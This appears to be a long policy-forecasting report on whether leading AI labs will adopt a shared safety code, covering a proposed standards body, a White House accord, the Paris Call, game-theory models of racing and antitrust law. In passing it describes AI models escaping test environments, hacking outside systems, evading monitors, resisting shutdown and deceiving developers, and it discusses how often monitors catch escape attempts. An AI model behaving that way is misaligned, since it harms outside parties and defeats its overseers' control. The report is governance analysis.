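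The objection is a good reason to give smaller developers a say, and perhaps to make the tests cheaper for them. It is a weaker reason to exempt open models altogether. An open model with the same dangerous abilities as a closed one would be harder to contain, because nobody could recall the copies.

Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a more general criticism, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up a new organisation without solving the problem. This is a fair point, since the labs had also meant to develop shared standards through the Forum. SAFA is supposed to have more power to act than the Forum, but so far that is only an intention.

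The labs approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, 金融界 reports. The working group also considered Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. As scientific advisers, it considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Barnes and Christiano have both spent years studying whether AI systems could escape human control, so SAFA would probably work on that risk if either joined. But some of the candidates hadn't been approached, and they might say no.

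SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December. A year-end launch would have to come within four weeks, so early 2027 looks more likely.

Launching SAFA wouldn't be enough to make the answer yes, just as founding the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 wasn't. SAFA would also need a fourth leading lab. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, if its training runs are large enough to qualify.

SAFA could matter more to a related forecast question, about a private US standards organisation that a majority of leading labs have joined. If there are five leading labs, SAFA's three founders are already a majority. If Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also count, there are eight, and two more of them would have to join SAFA to make a majority.

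### What the accord contains

Five days after the report on SAFA, the White House got signatures from a larger group, including the two chief executives who had opposed the federal body.

The document has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference that day. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not, though they had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

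The companies promised four "layers" of controls and audits for frontier models.

The innermost layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The problems that year had been almost exactly of this kind. Covering training is an improvement on 2023, when the promise to test models applied only to major public releases.

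An internal team also checks whether the controls are working and whether people are fixing the problems the controls reveal. Banks similarly separate the people who check a control from those who run it.

An external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment of the same controls. This is probably the biggest new promise for most of the signatories. All five leading labs have now made it, but only one of them, Anthropic, already provided for a yearly outside review of compliance in its own safety framework.

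The last layer is a committee of independent directors, who receive reports from everyone else and make sure problems are fixed. This lets bad news reach people who can overrule the chief executive, although it helps less if the chief executive controls most of the shareholders' votes.

Suppose a model leaves its test environment and breaks into a hospital's computers. Under the accord, the lab's monitoring system should detect this. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, the external auditor should determine whether the failure was a one-off, and the board committee should make sure the system is repaired. These steps would be useful, but the accord wouldn't require the lab to tell the hospital, warn other labs whose models might do the same, or stop using the model in the meantime. The Seoul commitments, made two years earlier, are stricter in that they include a promise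 to stop.

The auditor's job is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a lab designed a monitoring system to catch half of all escape attempts, and it did catch half, the auditor could truthfully report that the system was working as intended. But if the model made ten attempts, the chance of catching all ten would be about one in a thousand.

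Besides the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices as their models become more capable. This is the only promise in the accord that no company can keep by itself. It is also the most open-ended, because the companies didn't promise to adopt any standards they develop.

### "Morally binding"

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino points out. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

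The comparison to a constitution is generous, because a constitution usually comes with courts to enforce it. "Morally binding" is more accurate. A company that ignored the accord would be breaking a public promise that its leader had signed beside the president. That could hurt companies that sell to the government or need its permission to export chips, but how much depends mostly on whether the president still cares about the accord, and presidents lose interest or leave office.

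The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and say they will carry them out whether or not that happens. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to do this. However, Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

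Those present disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as finished, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord even though they had opposed a federal standards body. The two positions can be consistent, because a body with federal backing could have overruled Meta and Nvidia, while the accord lets each company design its own controls and choose its own auditor. Their signatures are evidence that the two companies will accept outside checks on those terms, but not that either would let its competitors, or an organisation its competitors founded, decide what counts as safe.

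### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA, so he has first-hand experience of the kind of arrangement the labs originally wanted.

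A 31 December deadline for the companies to hire their external auditors has also been linked to the Force, but it is unconfirmed. Such a deadline would help the accord, because anybody could check on 1 January which companies had hired an auditor, and the others could no longer excuse themselves by saying they were still looking.

However, a lab could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December and not receive an assessment until the summer. Hurrying is also risky, because SAFA hasn't accredited anyone yet and six large companies would be competing for a small number of qualified people. Some might settle for a general accounting firm that can confirm that a committee met but not that a monitoring system would catch a deceptive model.

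A deadline would make the accord more like a code, because others could tell if a company missed it. But the government would be the one demanding it, so the accord would be no more of an agreement between the labs.

### Does the accord pass the four tests?

The accord has enough leading labs, and would still have enough if one dropped out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed, the first time since Seoul that all five have signed the same agreement. Nvidia very likely counts too.

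It is also official, because the heads of the companies signed it themselves and the president published it. Whether it is a "code" is slightly less clear, because "robust" internal controls could mean almost anything. But a company with no external auditor or no board committee would plainly be breaking the rules, and two checkable rules out of four are probably enough to make it a code.

The case for calling this an agreement is stronger than it was for the European code, which each company signed separately. Six competitors signed the same one-page document, called it a joint commitment and promised to keep meeting.

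Apart from the meetings, though, the accord is closer to six identical promises than to one shared promise. Most of its wording is about what each company will do by itself. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and ends with a commitment by "each of our companies". If Meta dismissed its auditor, Google could complain that Meta had gone back on a joint statement, but the accord gives Google no right to see Meta's audits or to get an explanation from Meta.

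That satisfies the loose reading but not the strict one. The accord also fails the strict reading because it doesn't mention loss of control and it leaves the most important measures to the companies.

The hardest test is whether preventing takeover is one of the accord's purposes. The title doesn't settle this, because "super intelligence" in the accord refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). If the term had its usual meaning of AI that is far more capable than people, the accord would almost have to be about keeping control of it.

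The best argument for a yes rests on the word "alignment" and the clause about hacking. Alignment normally means whether a model is pursuing the goals its developers intended. A company that worried only about terrorists and criminals would need to know what its models can do and whether they refuse dangerous requests, but would have less reason to monitor their alignment throughout training. The hacking clause is even more relevant, because it covers models that do something their developers didn't want without any malicious user. The timing fits too, since the meeting followed warnings from lab leaders that the industry might have to slow down or risk losing control. And the forecast question requires only that the code be "designed partly" to prevent takeover.

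The best argument for answering no is that a text about takeover would cover models that resist being shut down, copy themselves, deceive their developers or build their own successors. The EU code addresses all of these, but the four layers include none of them. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are the standard list of ways people might misuse AI. "Alignment" needn't refer to takeover either, since some developers use it for a model's willingness to follow any company policy. The hacking clause might be meant only to stop the labs from breaking into any more government websites. A model that scans a stranger's server because it has mistaken it for a practice target would violate the clause without threatening humanity. The signatories also needn't have shared a purpose. Amodei may have had loss of control in mind, while Trump seems mainly to have wanted to show that the industry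 could police itself.

The argument for a yes is somewhat stronger. In most takeover scenarios, an AI system has to leave the environment where its developers can watch it and get into computers it isn't supposed to use. A rule against this is partly a rule against takeover, even if its drafters were thinking mostly of the latest incident. A judge would probably accept this argument (perhaps 65%), but the text is so brief that a reasonable person could reject it.

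### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two later texts are less important for the forecast.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Google, Meta and the US government didn't sign. At most three of the five clearly leading labs could therefore have taken part, so a yes to this report's question would depend on companies such as Microsoft, which may or may not count as leading labs.

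The Paris Call commits labs to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts would be a useful addition to the White House accord, which has nothing similar. But the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a lab could skip outside testing without breaking its promise if it decided that testing wasn't appropriate for a particular model.

The Dumfries House Principles of December have to meet the same conditions, and statements of principle rarely meet the strict ones.

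### Where this leaves the 2027 date

The table compares the White House accord, SAFA and the Paris Call.

| | White House accord | SAFA, as planned | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly leading US labs | 5 | 3 | At most 3 |
| Agreement | One joint text, mostly separate promises | No rules to accept yet | One text, signed with governments |
| Official code | Signed by company heads and the president, two checkable rules | Not yet | Signed by companies, few firm duties |
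| Bearing on takeover | Alignment and unintended hacking | Depends on its standards | Outside tests and incident alerts |
| Loose reading | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Strict reading | No | No | No |

If the accord counts, the 2027 question is already settled, because the companies signed it three months before the earlier possible deadline of 1 January 2027. Nothing that happens to SAFA afterwards can change that, even if every signatory abandons the accord next year.

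If the accord doesn't count, very little can change by 1 January, but the labs could reach a strict yes by the end of 2027 in at least two ways. The accord's signatories could use their regular meetings to write an annex with specific measures against loss of control, and promise one another to follow it. This would need no new organisation and could involve all six companies, but at least four would have to want it. Alternatively, SAFA could launch, recruit a fourth leading lab and make its standards a condition of membership. This route starts with fewer labs but seems more promising, because SAFA's founders have shown more interest in detailed rules.

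A judge who had to give a single answer for 1 January 2027 could also say yes because of the EU code alone. The chance of that was about 60% at the end of 2025. A judge who rejected the code would probably do so because the labs hadn't agreed it with each other. The accord partly meets that objection, and there is perhaps a 60% chance that such a judge would find it enough of an agreement. Multiplying that by the 65% chance that the accord passes the test of purpose gives about 39%. Applied to the 40% of cases in which the judge rejects the code, this adds roughly 16 percentage points and raises the chance of a yes to about 75%.

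That figure is mostly a judgment about how somebody would interpret the question. On the strict reading, the labs have still not agreed on a shared safety code as of early December 2026.

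## Why is agreement between competitors hard?

A lab that follows a safety code bears all the expense and delay itself, but everybody benefits if the code prevents a disaster. The leading labs could therefore all want a code and still be tempted to break it. The temptation is weaker if they fear the same disaster and trust each other to help avoid it, and several lab leaders now describe their situation in roughly those terms. Pressure from investors and from labs outside the code is harder to remove.

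### Two labs and one code

Suppose two equally strong labs have signed a code. Each can follow it or secretly break it, for example by skipping a month of tests. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for lab A and then for lab B, counting money, reputation and safety together.

| | B follows | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

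Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to follow a safety code. If B follows it, A gets 3 points by following it and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 point by following it and 2 by breaking it. A does one point better by breaking the code in either case, and so does B. So both break it and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a lab that believes its competitor's promise still does better by cheating.

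A penalty can solve this problem. Suppose an auditor catches a lab that breaks the code with probability p, and the lab then pays a fine worth 4 points. The fine reduces the average payoff from breaking the code by 4p. If B follows the code, A gets 3 by following it and 4 − 4p by breaking it. If B breaks the code, A gets 1 by following it and 2 − 4p by breaking it. In both cases, A does better by following the code if p is more than one quarter, so an auditor who caught one violation in three would be good enough.

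A fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating. A fine worth half a point would not deter anyone, even if an auditor caught every violation, because it would be no larger than the gain.

### When both labs fear the same disaster

If both labs believe that a violation by either could lead to a catastrophe for both, they will value following the code together more, say at 5 points each instead of 3.

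| | B follows | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B follows, A now does best by following too, because 5 is more than 4. If B breaks, A still does best by breaking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Neither lab wants to cheat, but each might cheat because it fears the other will.

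If A thinks B will follow the code with probability q, following is worth 5q + 1(1 − q) to A on average and breaking it is worth 4q + 2(1 − q). Following is better if q is more than one half. A weak penalty lowers that threshold, even though it would be too small to change A's choice in the first table. With a 10% chance of the same 4-point fine, following is better for A if q is more than 30%.

Trust gets harder as more labs join. Suppose four labs sign the code, and following it is worthwhile only if all the others do too. To be 50% confident that its three competitors will all follow the code, a lab must be about 79% confident in each, if their decisions are independent. With five labs, that rises to 84%. Requiring every lab to follow is probably too pessimistic, since the code may still do some good if only three of the four do.

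*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then all at OpenAI, uses this kind of comparison to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Labs are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more when they all cooperate, lose less when a competitor cheats, gain less from cheating, and suffer more when everybody cheats. The last four factors correspond to the four outcomes in the table.

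A shared code can change some of the conditions that make agreement hard. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) proposes a scheme in which labs pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. A lab that found a problem in its own model would then worry less that competitors would overtake it while it fixed the problem. However, Lawfare warns that such a pause might violate antitrust law.

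### How a race changes the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability, then chooses how cautious to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing disaster.

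In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on another team's success falls as what they call enmity rises, from 1 at zero enmity, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 0 at full enmity, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, each team's best choice is:

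caution = highest possible ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Caution can't exceed 1. If the highest possible ability is also 1, a team can make up for even the largest gap in ability by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |
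| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 67% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk of disaster. Extra competitors do too, except in some cases where teams know only their own ability. Less obviously, knowing rivals' abilities can also raise the risk. When everyone knows every team's ability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its caution equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know how close the runner-up was would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

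A code that makes labs share their test results would build trust, but it would also let each lab see how close its competitors are. The sample clause on automated research, for instance, has the auditor send each model's results to all the signatories. It would be safer for the auditor to report whether each lab had followed the rules and keep the scores confidential.

The percentages are not forecasts. In this model there is one race with one winner, and a team can't gain anything by coming second.

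### Does "race" overstate the conflict?

Askell and colleagues doubt several of these assumptions. Being first may not be worth much, because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers. The race may also have no end, so a company would have to keep working to stay ahead. And people who focus on who is winning may forget what everyone could gain or lose, and so overestimate how much labs' interests conflict. For most of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they find this assumption implausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling.

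Cooperation is easier if there is no finishing line, because a lab that cheats now will face the same competitors later. In the first table, if B follows the code until it catches A cheating and never follows it again, A gains one point now by cheating (4 instead of 3) but loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). A does better by following the code as long as the chance of another round after each one is more than one half.

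That argument weakens if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Askell and colleagues note that very fast progress would make the situation more like a game played only once. A lab that expected to be far ahead of everyone within a year would lose little if the others stopped cooperating. A code may therefore be hardest to keep when it matters most, which is a good reason to agree on one early.

### What the labs say would let them slow down

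In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They accepted that "intense competitive pressure" made it too risky for any lab to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

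*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded the White House accord, gives the most detailed conditions. Amodei had become worried about AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

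1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what other labs did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks some of this will need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

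Only the second step would be a shared safety code. The first would make such a code easier to trust, because evaluators inside a lab are more likely to notice a violation. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that the supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. In terms of the first table, the evaluators increase p, but this has no effect without a fine.

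OpenAI's leaders have asked for similar things, with more emphasis on governments. In June, the company argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, it paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, and eleven days later he promised the UN that OpenAI would slow down.

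*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also quickly agreed with Amodei. Hassabis's agreement fits Google DeepMind's existing view that some precautions work only if all relevant labs take them, but Musk's fits less well with xAI's description of loss of control as speculative. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but Mark Zuckerberg opposed a federal standards body.

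Most of these statements sound like descriptions of a stag hunt, in which each lab would follow a code if it expected the others to. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it gains if its competitors slow down. Actions that put a lab at a disadvantage are better evidence of which situation it is in.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

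Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, so it is prepared to wait roughly four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition reduces caution, though Anthropic may extend its wait, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step.

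Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly small. Häggström assumes that Anthropic will go through six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add 12 to 18 months.

Amodei also hopes that labs will copy each other's good safety practices without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. This rewards labs for following the code. But Amodei admits that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects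 that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

### American labs that stay out

Even if four labs trusted each other completely, a fifth could refuse to sign and use the time to catch up. This could easily happen, since SAFA's planners don't expect Meta to join the first round.

In the race model, five fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's ability face an 80% chance of disaster. If all five signed a code that made them act as a single team, there would be no race and no reason to take risks. If only four signed, there would in effect be two teams, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. One outsider would therefore bring back more than half of the danger. A real code would not unite its members this completely, so it would reduce the danger less.

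One remedy is to make the strictest duties conditional, as Anthropic does with its promise to delay dangerous models. A shared code could suspend its halting rule when a company that hasn't signed gets too close to those that have. Labs would then risk less by signing, but the rule would be most likely to lapse in a close race. The other remedy is to make outsiders comply, which is why Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators.

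### Chinese and open-weight models

An American code would not bind Chinese labs. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this objection to Amodei's proposal, and Amodei himself used to find it convincing. In January 2026, he still thought a slowdown was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

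If a code slowed American labs down, the time they gained for safety work before Chinese labs caught up would equal their original lead, whatever pace they agreed on. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and agree to work at half speed, while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead lasts a year, in which the American labs make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years and they make 18 months' worth of progress, which again gains them six months.

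Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. If the American lead over Chinese labs is shorter than that, a code among American labs can't gain that much time without giving up the lead, unless something slows the Chinese labs too.

Limits on chip exports might slow Chinese labs. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic also argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models, they might slow down a little anyway if American labs did.

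The US could also reach an understanding with China. The White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. China would have a reason to take part if it believed that takeover was a real danger, since an AI system that escaped from an American lab would threaten China too.

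Some critics question whether there is much of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies promoted the idea because it served their interests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These are fair questions, but a lab deciding whether to sign a code may care more about what US officials believe about the race than about whether they are right.

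The objection that a code would help China catch up applies mainly to rules that slow labs down. Telling other labs that a model has escaped takes little time. Protecting models' weights makes them harder to steal, so people who worry mostly about China should want a code to require it.

Open-weight models, whether Chinese or American, raise a different problem because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published. A code can prevent such a release only if the developer signs it first. But signatories that find a dangerous ability in their own models first can warn others and help fix vulnerable software before an open model has the same ability. How much this helps depends on how far behind the open models are.

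### Investors

In January, Amodei described the commercial temptation as a trap, because AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81 billion and brought in many new shareholders who may dislike delays. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while Amodei was calling for restraint, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the listing.

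But investors do not automatically punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its training delay, eleven days after the listing. According to Parekh, they were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, after falling below the $83 offer price the week before.

That is encouraging but weak evidence. The delay was short, and Anthropic was in a strong position. The price was also moving a lot that week, so it may have risen for other reasons. Shareholders might react very differently to a six-month delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers.

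Investors would be less likely to object to a shared code than to one company slowing down alone, because a delay that applies to every lab doesn't send customers to a competitor. Many large investors also own shares in several AI companies, so they have less to gain when one overtakes another. They could still object to a code that reduced the whole industry's revenue.

### Labs that doubt the danger

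Some people in the industry think takeover is a serious risk. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Trent sees such warnings as marketing by Anthropic, and a slowdown as a way to keep competitors out.

One lab that doubts the risk of takeover can be enough to make a code fail. Suppose lab A fears takeover and gets 5 points if both labs follow the code, as in the second table, while lab B doesn't fear it and gets 3, as in the first. B will break the code whatever A does. A can work this out, so it breaks the code too, and both get 2. Trust can't help, because A is right to expect B to cheat, but a penalty can. If B faces a 4-point fine and a more than one-quarter chance of being caught, it does better by following the code, and then so does A. A code that includes sceptical labs therefore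 needs stronger enforcement than one among labs that all fear takeover.

Sceptics may have other reasons to sign. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers can bring lawsuits and lose customers, whether or not anyone thinks it is a step towards takeover. The White House accord shows that six companies with quite different views of the danger can accept a rule against unintended hacking. But a lab that considers takeover a fantasy may refuse to sign a text that mentions it. If the others drop the words "loss of control" to get its signature, the code could satisfy the loose reading of the forecast question, but not the strict one.

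## Would antitrust law allow it?

US antitrust law would probably allow a code made up of tests, audits, security measures and incident reports. The serious legal risk comes from promises to slow down together, which would also do the most to relieve competitive pressure. Antitrust law is therefore unlikely to prevent a yes on either reading of the forecast question, but it could keep a joint pause out of the code.

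### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate companies. Anthropic wouldn't violate section 1 by delaying a model on its own initiative, but it might if it delayed because Google had promised to delay too.

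Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court doesn't ask whether it did any good.

Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then argue that it also helps competition, for example by giving customers better information. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

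Losing an antitrust suit is expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages. Suppose 20 million people subscribe to AI services, and a jury finds that an illegal six-month pause cost each of them $2 a month in lost improvements. The court would triple the $240 million in damages to $720 million. Plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, and that company can't make the others pay their share. A lab's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement even if they think it is probably legal.

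### Which clauses are risky?

The table gives a rough ranking of clauses that a code might contain.

| Clause | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on threats | Low | Each lab can still build and sell what it likes |
| Common tests | Low | Results help customers compare models |
| Common auditors | Low to medium | Auditors see competitors' secrets, and those the labs reject lose business |
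| Shared release conditions | Medium | Labs agree to withhold some products, but each can release once it meets the conditions |
| An agreed pause or cap on training | High | Labs directly limit what they produce and how fast they improve it |
| Refusing to deal with companies outside the code | High | Signatories use their combined power to weaken competitors |

The details of a clause could raise or lower its antitrust risk. OpenAI could safely tell Google how a model had evaded a monitor, but not that it planned to launch the model in March at $30 a month. Even the Frontier Model Forum's limited information sharing needs rules to keep safety discussions separate from commercial ones. Antitrust risk is a second reason for an external auditor to keep each lab's test scores confidential.

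Shared release conditions are legally safer if they depend on the state of each lab's model. If labs agree not to release a model until an auditor has checked its security, they can still compete to pass first, whereas an agreement to release nothing before 1 June would stop a faster lab from releasing sooner. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) considers a case in between, in which several labs agree to give only trusted partners access to their new models at first. This would make it harder for Chinese labs to copy the models by training on their outputs, but a court might see it as a limit on supply and treat it as illegal in itself. Labs would face a similar problem if they agreed to let the US government examine unreleased models for longer than the 30 days in a recent executive order.

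A halting clause carries less antitrust risk if each lab has to stop only when its own model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett propose that the other labs stop as well, which would relieve competitive pressure better but is much riskier.

The easiest way to get labs to join a safety code would be to refuse to deal with those that don't. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips. If they all signed the code and agreed not to supply any lab that hadn't, few labs could stay out for long. But this agreement would be legally risky because it would be so effective. Courts are most likely to condemn a boycott outright when its members control something that their competitors need.

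### Safety as a defence

The labs' best argument for a pause is that competition pushes them to release models before the models are safe. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would produce cheap and dangerous designs. The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason may consider only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and that it is for Congress to decide whether competition itself is bad for the public.

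The Court confirmed this approach in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes' pay, when it refused to relax the law for an organisation with social as well as commercial aims. If the Court applied the same reasoning to AI, the labs would have to defend a pause by showing that it had improved competition, not that it had made a takeover less likely.

The engineers' case is less of a threat to the rest of a code. The Court accepted that professional rules can promote competition, and a common test that shows customers which models are safer plausibly promotes it. The engineers' rule was also much broader than necessary, since it applied to simple projects as well as dangerous ones. A clause that covered only models with particular abilities would be easier to defend.

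An agreement to slow innovation can violate antitrust law even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution. The carmakers settled, so the case set no precedent. The alleged agreement also kept a safety technology off the market, whereas a pause in AI development would be meant to give safety research time to catch up. But after the engineers' case, it is doubtful that this difference would help the labs much.

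A court may soon have to consider part of this question. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs include no internal documents in their complaint and don't claim that the safety worries are fake. They rely on executives' public statements. In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for labs to coordinate and acknowledged that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance.

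On this evidence the case looks weak. Chief executives can agree that slowing down would be wise without promising each other to do it, and working on a standards body isn't the same as delaying a model. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they found private messages about who would delay what. But the suit shows that conditional promises are risky. A lab that announces it will slow down if its competitors do may only be explaining its policy, but if a competitor then slows down, a plaintiff can argue that the two labs made a deal.

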